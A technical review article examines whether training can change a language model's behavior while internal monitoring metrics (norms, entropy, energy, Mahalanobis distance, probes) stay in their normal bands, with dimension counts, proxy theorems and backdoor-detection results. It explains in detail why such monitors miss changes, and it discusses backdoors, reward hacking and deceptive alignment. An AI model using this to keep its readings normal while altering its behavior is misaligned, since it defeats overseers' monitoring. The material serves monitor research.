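# Can Training Keep a Model's Internal Health Metrics Normal While Its Behavior Changes?

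## What an internal health metric measures and what keeping it normal means

An internal health metric is a single number that engineers compute from a neural network's internal state or output probabilities while the network runs, and compare with its values during normal operation. It is one tool for monitoring AI. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines an AI system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. That evidence includes internal computations, which AISI counts among four "oversight surfaces", alongside the "thinking" text that many models write before answering.

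A language model produces more than a hundred thousand internal numbers for every word or so of text, and a health metric summarizes them in a single number. Training can therefore change the model's behavior while changing the metric little or not at all.

### From text to probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer uses information from the earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector. The vectors at these stages are called the model's activations, internal state or, in many papers, hidden states. The main model in *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of shortcuts in physics questions, is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so it produces about 100,000 numbers for each token.

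From the last vector the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

A monitor can take readings from any stage of this process. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of hallucination (fluent but false or unsupported output), grouping them by whether they need access to the text alone, the probabilities, or the activations. Deeper access raised the best achievable performance but did not guarantee an improvement. Health metrics use the probabilities or the activations.

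### The metrics and what each was meant to indicate

The norm is the length of an activation vector $h$ with $d$ entries:

$$\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2}$$

The activation norm measures how large a layer's activations are. A norm that suddenly grows or collapses from one layer to the next suggests that the computation is not running as usual.

Entropy describes the output probabilities:

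$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when every token is equally likely. People use it to gauge uncertainty. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that the log-probability of a token the model samples equals $-H$ on average, so entropy measures how surprising the model's own next token will be on average. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same formula in a comparison of 50 uncertainty estimators.

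The energy score works on the logits before softmax:

$$E = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

where $T$ is a scaling constant, usually 1. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it for image classifiers as a sign of unfamiliar input. Their reasoning was that ordinary training pushes energy down on the kind of data the network learns from, so a high value suggests something else. *D$^2$HScore* (2025) carries the formula over to language models by summing over the vocabulary and averaging over tokens. Energy retains something that probabilities lose. As *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) explains, softmax normalizes away the overall size of the logits.

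Mahalanobis distance also targets unfamiliarity, but in the activations:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation on normal data and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much normal activations vary in each direction and together. A small deviation adds a lot to the distance if normal data never vary that way. Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced a version for image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which measures the distance to the nearest class average at each layer. For 3,584 coordinates, $\Sigma$ has about 6.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred examples, and several recent monitors keep only each coordinate's own standard deviation. Others first average the activations over all the tokens of a text.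 *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a toy case in which normal and abnormal sequences have the same average, so the distance cannot separate them.

KL divergence needs two distributions, for instance the next-token probabilities $p$ of a changed model and $q$ of the original on the same text:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two token distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero only when they give every token the same probability, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. Developers use it to measure how much training has changed a model's output from its starting point.

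A linear probe is a small classifier on an activation vector:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit a probe's weights $w$ and offset $b$ on labeled examples of some property, and the score then estimates whether the property is present. *Confidence Without Cause* includes a probe for whether the model will answer correctly. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports probes for reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what was intended. A probe is much more specific than a norm because researchers choose in advance what it should detect, but it still depends on only one direction, $w$, out of thousands.

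A made-up vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show how differently some of these numbers respond to the same event.

| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Energy ($T=1$) | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (original) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | −2.41 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | −5.41 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.83 | −2.41 | 0.42 |

Adding 3 to every logit changes the energy substantially without changing what the model outputs. Swapping the top two logits changes the preferred answer but leaves both entropy and energy the same. KL divergence does reflect the swap, because it compares the probabilities token by token.

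### A monitor that summarizes hidden states

Real monitors often combine several such numbers. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, gets by with three for an image classifier: a Mahalanobis distance, a similarity score and the entropy. Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MULTIHALUDET*, built a larger one to detect hallucinations in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. They run a question and a candidate answer through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and collect the activations at 32 layers. For each layer they record the norm, mean, standard deviation, extreme values, two measures of how many entries are at or near zero, the median absolute deviation (a measure of spread that outliers hardly affect) and the kurtosis:

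$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{(h_1 - a)^4 + (h_2 - a)^4 + \dots + (h_d - a)^4}{d \, s^4}$$

where $a$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries. Because of the fourth power, a few very large entries dominate the sum. Kurtosis is about 3 for bell-shaped data and climbs steeply when a handful of coordinates tower over the rest. To this list Alvi and colleagues add figures for the whole pass, among them the entropy, the highest next-token probabilities, and how the norm grows and fluctuates from layer to layer.

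Each vector in these two models has 4,096 entries. Shuffling them would leave every per-layer statistic on the list unchanged, even though the next layer would receive a very different input. A trained classifier then combines the statistics to produce the final classification. It can detect informative combinations, but it can't recover information the statistics omit, such as the order of the entries.

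### How engineers set the normal band

A metric only becomes an alarm once someone decides which values are normal. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give an unusually clean recipe. They study AI agents that stop before a task is done and raise no error. They record the activation $h_t$ just before each step $t$ of a run, and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every coordinate over trusted, successful runs only. The score of a step is

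$$z_t = \frac{\|(h_t - \mu)/\sigma\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

and the score of a run is that of its most unusual step. They then set the threshold at the value that 10% of trusted runs exceed. No example of failure enters the procedure. Alvi and colleagues, by contrast, choose their cutoff with labeled hallucinations in hand.

The 10% is the chosen false alarm rate. Lowering it produces fewer false alarms but widens the band. Liu and colleagues likewise set the energy threshold on normal data, so that a high fraction of normal inputs passes.

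These bands have only an upper limit. A $z_t$ close to zero would mean an activation almost identical to the average one, which may itself be unusual, but it raises no alarm. Other monitors have both upper and lower limits. The one in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), which tracks a program's observations rather than its activations, stores the range that each statistic covered in normal runs and raises an alarm when a value falls outside it.

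### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For each example, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the desired next token. The procedure calculates how each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. LoRA, a common variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The usual loss doesn't include norms or distances. The activations shift because the weights do, and how the activations shift depends on which solution the procedure happens to find.

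In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives each one a reward $R$, and training makes attempts with above-average reward more probable. Because the model isn't copying example answers, it can discover strategies that nobody demonstrated, including reward hacking. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, so training maximizes $R - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has strayed and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

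### How training pressure reaches a metric

Optimization pressure is the push that training exerts on a quantity because the quantity affects the reward or the loss. Some health metrics are under much more of this pressure than others.

At one extreme, the metric is the training target. A developer might reward a model for low entropy, hoping that certainty goes with being right. This training lowers entropy by design, so a low value afterwards is poor evidence that the model's certainty is justified.

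More often training aims at something else and the metric enters as a side condition, through a penalty, a filter or a hard constraint. Liu and colleagues offer a worked example. In one use of their score they fine-tune the classifier with an extra loss term, part of which is

$$\max(0,\; E(x) - m)^2$$

for normal inputs $x$ and a chosen margin $m$. The term is positive while the energy lies above the margin and exactly zero below it. Inside the permitted region it exerts no force at all, and the rest of the loss decides where the network ends up. A filter can work without any formula. If a team trains ten versions of a model and releases one whose dashboard looks normal, the team has selected for a normal dashboard, whatever the training code contained.

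People may also monitor the metric without using it in training. Liu and colleagues also use energy this way, on networks they do not modify. Nothing in training then pushes the metric toward its usual range, but it may stay there anyway if training happens to change aspects of the internal state that the metric does not measure.

### What it means for the metric to stay normal

Engineers set a band $B$ for a metric $m$ from the values $m$ takes on a model $M$'s normal inputs. Training or editing turns $M$ into $M'$, which gives different answers or takes different actions on inputs that matter. The metric has stayed normal if its values for $M'$ fall inside $B$ about as often as they did for $M$. The definition doesn't require every value to fall inside $B$ because even the original model's values fall outside it on some good runs, 10% of them in Naagarajan and Streif's recipe.

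The normal band has to be set before the model changes. If engineers refit the threshold on runs of $M'$ that they take to be good, the alarm rate on such runs returns to 10% by construction, whatever $M'$ has learned to do. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) tests a monitor whose band is set late. The monitor treats the path of the activations through the layers as a "health signal" and reduces it to one distance. It is calibrated on 200 clean inputs to the deployed model, which may already contain a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger in the input sets off). It can catch a triggered input that looks odd next to clean ones. In two of 56 test combinations, however, the planted behavior had leaked into the model's responses to clean inputs, so triggered and clean inputs looked much alike and about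 77% of the triggered ones passed.

A metric that stays normal while behavior changes is easy to confuse with the reverse case, where the metric changes but behavior does not. The reverse case produces a false alarm. In the second row of the table, for example, the energy drops by 3 and every probability stays the same. Norms at the last layer can also change without affecting behavior, since most current language models rescale the final vector to a standard size before computing logits. The monitor in *Blind to What They Can Fix* likewise responds to change whether or not the program is failing.

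In the other case, the metric moves in a direction that has no alarm. Suppose engineers worry about confusion and flag only high entropy, and training then drives entropy close to zero. The value stays inside the one-sided band despite being far from its original level, and a minimum threshold would have caught the drop. When the values before and after the change are the same, as they are for entropy and energy in the last row of the table, no threshold on those numbers can distinguish the two models.

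## How many directions a few statistics leave free

Counting dimensions gives a rough idea of how many internal states a monitor can't distinguish because all their health metrics match.

### Counting at one position

The activation vector $h$ at one layer for one token has $d$ entries, so it is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A monitor with $k$ metrics computes $k$ readings from it, $m_1(h), \dots, m_k(h)$. Fixing one reading puts one equation on the $d$ entries. In three dimensions, for example, the vectors of norm 5 form a sphere, on which a point can still move in two independent directions. Fixing a second reading usually reduces the sphere to a curve. In $d$ dimensions, each equation also usually removes one dimension, so the vectors that share all $k$ readings form a surface of dimension $d - k$.

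This rule, known as the regular value theorem, requires the gradients of the $k$ metrics to be linearly independent (none may be a combination of the others) at every point of the surface. A metric's gradient is the direction in which its value rises fastest. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to find the dimension of the set of weights that solve a learning problem. Redundant metrics break the condition, but they only leave more directions free. For example, fixing the mean of the entries also fixes their sum, so the two metrics impose only one constraint. Extreme values can leave much less freedom. Entropy reaches its maximum only when all the logits are equal, so a model at maximum entropy can produce only one set of probabilities, whatever the value of $d - k$.

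Alvi and colleagues monitored vectors with 4,096 entries. Fixing three readings at exact values leaves 4,096 − 3 = 4,093 directions free at each position. A normal band allows a range of values for each reading, so the permitted region has all 4,096 dimensions but is thin in up to three of them.

How much would it cost a task to stay on the surface? Let $g$ be the task gradient, the direction in which a small change to $h$ would improve the task fastest, scaled to length 1. Choose perpendicular axes so that the first $k$ of them span the gradients of the metrics. The squared coordinates of $g$ add up to 1. If $g$ points in a random direction, no axis is special, so each squared coordinate averages $1/d$. Staying on the surface means deleting the first $k$ coordinates, and the average loss of squared length is

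$$\frac{k}{d} = \frac{3}{4096} \approx 0.07\%$$

For small steps, the improvement along what remains of $g$ is proportional to its squared length, so the task improves at 99.93% of the unconstrained rate.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the task gradient is random, because real task gradients are not. If $g$ makes an angle $\varphi$ with the span of the metric gradients, the fraction lost is $\cos^2 \varphi$, which can be as high as 100%. For instance, a task that rewards confident answers has a gradient that lies largely along the entropy gradient.

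### Same readings, different answer

The count describes small movements. States can also share their readings while lying far apart, as two sets of logits over three tokens show.

| Logits | Probabilities | Norm | Entropy (nats) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 3.16 | 0.52 | −3.17 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 0.11, 0.84, 0.04 | 3.16 | 0.52 | −3.17 |

The first token is more likely in one case and the second in the other. All three metrics are computed from sums over the entries (the norm then takes a root and the energy a logarithm), so reordering the entries doesn't change them.

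This example has three unknowns and three readings, so the count gives $3 - 3 = 0$ free directions. This is correct for small changes to the logits, because the three gradients are independent at (3, 1, 0) and any such change alters at least one reading. But the three numbers can be arranged in six orders, all of which give the same readings. An engineer who checks only the finished model would miss any change in the metrics as the logits moved from one order to another. KL divergence from the original does distinguish the orders, and is 1.46 nats when the 3 and the 1 are swapped.

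### Counting over weights

Training changes the weights rather than setting each activation separately. Every input passes through the same weights, so a change that works for one input may disturb the readings on another. We therefore have to redo the count with the weights as the unknowns.

Suppose engineers require all $k$ readings to stay exactly as they were on each of $N$ inputs. This imposes at most $Nk$ independent equations on the weights. Three readings on a million inputs give at most 3 million, while a mid-sized language model has 8 billion weights. The original weights satisfy every equation, so at least one solution exists. Where the equations are independent, the solutions form a surface with about 7,997 million dimensions, so the constraints remove about 0.04% of the total.

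This figure is less impressive than it looks because many of the free directions don't change the network's outputs. In a network built from ReLU units (which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero), doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. Araya and colleagues need a catalog of such redundancies to measure the solutions of even shallow networks, and nobody has a complete catalog for deep ones.

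The other problem is the choice of $N$. If the monitor takes its three readings at every token and each input is 1,000 tokens long, the 3 million equations become 3 billion, which is more than a third of the number of weights. Beyond about 2.7 billion token positions, the equations outnumber the weights, and the count no longer guarantees any free direction. In practice, nobody demands exact equality at every token. A team that watches three averages over a day's traffic imposes only three constraints, and a rare behavior can have too little effect on an average to be noticed. Limits on average divergence have the same problem.

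A large surface of normal-looking weights is only worrying if some of those weights produce the changed behavior. Call the number of weights $P$. If the new behavior amounts to $c$ independent conditions on them, the weights that produce it form a set of dimension $P - c$, and $c$ is the set's codimension. For flat sets Araya and colleagues prove a sharp rule: a randomly placed plane meets the set with probability one if the plane's dimension is at least $c$, and with probability zero if it is smaller. Treating the normal-looking weights as such a plane, the two sets meet whenever

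$$P - Nk \ge c$$

In the example, a behavior would have to impose more than 7,997 million independent conditions before the two sets could be expected not to intersect.

The real sets are neither flat nor randomly placed. Araya and colleagues also prove that no random lower-dimensional plane is certain to hit a bounded solution set. So the size of the margin makes the inequality a fairly good reason to expect overlap, but it doesn't prove that the sets overlap in a particular model.

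### How few directions a change of behavior can need

Experiments on restricted training suggest that $c$ is often small. In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with 20,500 to 272,500 weights, but let the weights move only within a randomly chosen plane through the starting point. They tried planes of many dimensions and recorded how often training reached a given accuracy. This success rate jumped from 0 to 1 at a threshold dimension that was a small fraction of the number of weights. The threshold was higher for higher accuracies, but at high accuracies a few steps of ordinary training beforehand lowered it. This matters for fine-tuning, which starts from a model that can already do a great deal.

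*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result so far, in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model was trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Changing only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, and changing 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers reached only 83% with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that this method has to absorb many irrelevant details of the examples, while a reward carries little information besides what matters for the task.

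These 13 parameters are not 13 of the model's own weights, and they are not 13 random directions either. The method starts from a singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix $W$ into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. It keeps the top two and changes the matrix to

$$W' = W + U \Sigma \left( \sum_i v_i P_i \right) V^\top$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the top two directions and their strengths, the $P_i$ are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, and training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$. The model has 196 such matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers, and many of them share the same $v_i$. Morris and colleagues kept two directions because keeping more made the results worse. At each size, they reported the best of seven learning rates, averaged over three runs. Choosing 13 directions at random from 7.6 billion would be a much harder test.

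The gain also depends on the setup. In a second series, with training on harder problems, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training with 13 parameters. Its average over six math benchmarks rose more, from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained. Llama models needed around ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems before. Morris and colleagues tested only math tasks. They think the model probably had the knowledge already and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer.

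The experiment used no monitor, so it doesn't show whether any health metric would have stayed normal. Changes along strongly amplified directions might well show up in a norm. The 13 parameters alone may also be too few to keep the metrics constant. Holding three averages constant would leave 10 of the 13 directions free, but holding three readings constant on each of just five inputs would impose 15 equations on 13 unknowns and generally leave none. The result does support the assumption that $c$ is small, because it suggests that a useful change in behavior can take very few conditions, at least when the model already has the ability. Whether a monitored model can make such a change while its readings stay constant then depends on the billions of other directions.

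### What the count leaves open

Some changes in behavior cannot happen without changing a metric. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.6, and training raises that to 0.99. Before training, the entropy is at least 0.67 nats, its value when one other token has the remaining 0.4. After training, the entropy must be lower, because it is at most 0.18 nats even if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Thousands of directions still keep the entropy constant, but none of them leads to this behavior.

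That link follows from arithmetic, but a causal link can have a similar effect. If the model uses a probe's direction to decide whether to cheat, holding the probe's score constant will interfere with learning to cheat, unless the network can carry the same information along another direction. Counting the free directions does not show which of these is true of a given probe.

Training may also fail to find suitable weights even when they exist, because the usual loss does nothing to keep the readings constant. Random shifts in the activations would usually leave the readings normal. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along any one metric's gradient (64 is the square root of 4,096). A random shift a tenth as long as the activation vector raises the norm by about half a percent, which would put it outside few normal bands. But training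 pushes in consistent directions over many examples, and if one of those directions lies along a metric's gradient, the reading will change a lot. Developers can also choose the directions deliberately. Some editing methods restrict a weight change to directions that leave chosen activations unchanged, and some directions at the last layer have no effect on a classifier's output.

### Proxies that leave attributes out

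The situation is different when training rewards the metric itself. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theorem about what can then happen to everything the metric omits.

They represent the state of the world by $L$ attributes, each of which people want more of. True utility $U$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$. The function $C$ is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so at some point more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. An optimizer receives a proxy that rises with some attributes and ignores at least one, and it pushes the proxy toward its highest attainable value.

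If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the optimizer could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, which would raise the proxy further.

That need not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or worse than the chosen level. With compactness, but not without it, fully optimizing any such proxy is guaranteed to push true utility down to any chosen level or below it, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

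Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows why that last proviso matters. Suppose utility is $x + y$, neither attribute can go below zero, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Optimizing the proxy, $x$ alone, leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, with a utility of 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4, because $y$ can't fall below zero. Neth also objects that compactness rules out every utility function with a floor, even though proxies can fail for those functions too. Neth instead requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Under that condition, fully optimizing the proxy does harm whether or not utility has a floor.

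This applies to health metrics most directly when a developer rewards a metric without limit, such as ever lower entropy. A normal band exerts weaker pressure. In that case the task reward is the proxy, and the metrics are a few quantities that training has to leave alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing a suitable proxy is safe if *all* the omitted attributes stay constant, but three metrics hold only three quantities constant. They also show that people can do well by revising the proxy often, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This remedy requires an optimizer that wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy.

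A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can still fail. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with each of these attributes but trade them off at different rates than people do. In their example, an AI system that runs a restaurant has learned to value both meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives meals enough weight, its best plan is to serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that in bounded worlds, such a proxy can lead to any outcome where no attribute can increase without another decreasing, even the one that people like least among these.

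They add that their theorems establish only that such proxies exist. How likely training is to produce one depends on which functions it favors, and they cite evidence that learned functions tend to be simple. Likewise, the existence of free directions in a monitored network doesn't establish how likely training is to move along them.

### When a rare change can be detected

They also prove that, however strict the test, some value function agrees closely with the human one on almost every sampled state and still ranks the worst state highest. The two functions disagree in a region too small for the sample to reveal. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can still catch such a rare change at the moment it takes effect.

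An attacker and a defender play a game over a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that output 0 or 1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class. A trigger input $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with another function $f^*$ from the class that gives a different output on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger and has to say which, and a random guess is right half the time.

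The result depends on the VC dimension of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Straight lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3: they can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points in all sixteen. A high VC dimension means that the answers on some inputs put little restriction on the answers elsewhere. With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can achieve is

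$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}) \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". Reliable detection is therefore possible when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$. It may seem odd that rarer changes are easier to catch. The reason is that a function that departs from another in only a tiny region has to be an unusual member of its class.

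The defender exploits this by training a fresh function on samples from the function it received, using few enough that they probably miss the inputs where $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. The fresh function approximates the original. The defender repeats this several times, takes a majority vote on the suspicious input, and raises the alarm if the vote contradicts the function it received.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, $\varepsilon$ would have to be well below one in 8 billion. A change that affects one input in a million is far too common for the guarantee to cover. ARC replies that ordinary training would expose and remove such a common flaw if the training set grows in line with the number of parameters.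 It also notes that learning often works much better in practice than VC bounds imply, and that when it does, this defense would too.

The defense depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, the two functions would play symmetrical roles and no defender could do better than guessing. ARC is mainly interested in a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes training and badly otherwise. In that case the trigger comes from the model's own reasoning, and retraining on samples might reproduce the flaw, so ARC doubts that this defense would transfer.

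Computing time also limits the defender, because the exact strategy takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defense exists for every class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defense exists for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The defender in the game can also use the complete function, while a dashboard shows only three numbers, so the dashboard will fail wherever the defender must.

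A single number is enough, though, when the model is a decision tree, which tests one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf at depth 30 receives about one input in a billion. A change that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf, in the old tree or the new one, while a tree with 1,000 leaves sends fewer than one random input in a million to depth 30 or beyond. So the defender checks the depth and raises the alarm if it is large. Depth works as a health metric here because the tree's structure ties it to the change the defender is looking for.

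For Boolean formulas, which combine bits through AND and OR gates, the analogous check would flag any gate that receives an unusual pattern of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that evades this check and differs from a simpler formula on only a single input. On random inputs, every gate in it receives each possible pattern at least one time in eight, so no gate looks abnormal on the input where the two formulas differ. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the change, because one part of the rewritten formula switches on for only one input in $2^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits.

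## What norms and entropy miss that a learned probe can read

The dimension count shows that a model could hold a lot of information that its health metrics don't reflect, but not that real models hold any useful information of this kind. One way to find out is to compare simple statistics with a probe trained on the same activations, using ordinary models that nobody has trained to keep a metric normal.

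### Measuring what confidence and the norm leave out

Suppose a model assigns the same next-token probabilities at two places in a text, with 0.9 on its top token. At the first place, the text continues with that token, so the loss is −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11. At the second, it continues with a token the model gave a probability of 0.01, so the loss is 4.6. Entropy and every other statistic of those probabilities are the same at both places, but the activations in the middle layers may differ.

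Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tests whether they do. For each token of a Wikipedia text, a linear regression predicts the loss from the highest next-token probability $p$ and the activation norm:

$$\hat{\ell} = a + b\,p + c\,\|h\|_2$$

The target is 1 if the actual loss is higher than this prediction and 0 otherwise. A linear probe then learns to predict the target from the activations at one layer, while the model's weights stay frozen.

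Carmichael scores the probe with a partial rank correlation. This involves ranking the tokens by probe score, by loss, by $p$ and by norm, removing from the first two rankings whatever the other two explain, and correlating what remains. A value of 0 means that the probe adds nothing to confidence and the norm. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, gave these results:

| Statistic | Partial correlation with loss |
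|---|---|
| Sum of squared activations | −0.010 |
| Active ratio (share of active units) | −0.057 |
| Activation entropy | −0.110 |
| Activation norm | −0.002 |
| Learned linear probe | +0.282 |

The probe provides some information that the four formulas don't, but much of its signal is not new. In GPT-2, the raw correlation between probe score and loss is 0.514, and controlling for confidence and the norm lowers it to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the same controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 44% to 76%). An engineer who trained a probe to predict bad guesses without checking it against output confidence would mostly be measuring output confidence with more work.

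### How the target favors the probe

The table makes the simple statistics look worse than they are. The sum of squares ranks tokens exactly as the norm does, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order. Since the norm is one of the controls, the rows for both had to come out near zero, however well the norm predicts the target. The other two statistics are fixed formulas, while the probe has 769 parameters fitted to the target. Activation entropy would be a weak predictor even if its sign were reversed.

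Controlling for the norm alone is a fairer test of the norm. This leaves the probe's correlation unchanged at 0.514 in GPT-2 and lowers it only from 0.650 to 0.646 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the norm contains almost none of what the probe uses. The entropy of the output probabilities, which differs from the activation entropy in the table, contains much more. Adding it to the standard controls lowers the remaining correlation from 0.289 to 0.211 in GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 in Qwen2.5-7B. Carmichael also found that confidence, output entropy, Mahalanobis distance and how common the token is together accounted for about 67% of the raw signal, leaving about a third unexplained.

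Carmichael builds the target by subtracting confidence and the norm, then evaluates the probe with the same two controls, so the result could be circular. Several checks address this. Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the result by at most 0.017 in four models. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels averaged 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the real probe. The same procedure produced only 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, so it doesn't create a signal in every model. A correlation of 0.319 remained when a small neural network was used to predict loss from confidence and the norm, which allowed for a curved relationship.

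The most demanding check tests whether the last layer already contains the information. Carmichael trained another small network to predict loss from the final activations and added its predictions to the controls. This removed about half of GPT-2's remaining signal, leaving 0.140. These checks make a statistical artifact unlikely. They don't include a classifier trained on a long list of simple statistics, such as the one Alvi and colleagues built, so they don't show how closely such a classifier would match the probe.

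The probe's direction may explain why the norm does so badly. In GPT-2, it is almost perpendicular to the direction in which activations vary most (cosine 0.002), and the ten most variable directions together capture 3.7% of it. A norm adds up squares, so directions with large values dominate it, and a small but informative difference elsewhere barely changes the total.

### What the extra information is worth

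A correlation of 0.28 doesn't make the probe a strong error detector. Carmichael let the probe and output confidence each flag 20% of tokens in GPT-2, counting any token with above-median loss as an error. Errors that the probe flagged and confidence missed made up 14.9% of all errors, compared with 13.0% if the probe had flagged tokens at random. When each monitor flagged 10% of tokens, the figures were 10.8% for the probe and 8.1% for random flagging.

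Engineers most need something better than entropy for detecting confident errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents wrong answers that a model gives with high probability and little variation in meaning, even though it has the correct knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) predicts that such cases will dominate as models learn to say when they are unsure, because the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. Carmichael's probe doesn't solve this problem. On confidently wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its AUC was between 0.50 and 0.57 in three models.

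For other properties, probes compare very differently with output statistics. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to one earlier step with a wrong number. A linear probe almost always detected the corrupted context. In the instruction-tuned models they show, the highest entropy during the reply detected it no better than chance.

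In *Confidence Without Cause*, the results were closer, with a probe and a classifier trained on the model's output entropy performing about equally well. Both had to predict whether changing an irrelevant detail in a physics problem, such as the floor area of the laboratory, would lower the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5 nats. The test covered 135 sets of four problems that differ only in such a detail. The entropy classifier learned from the same labels as the probe, which makes it a fairer comparison than a fixed threshold.

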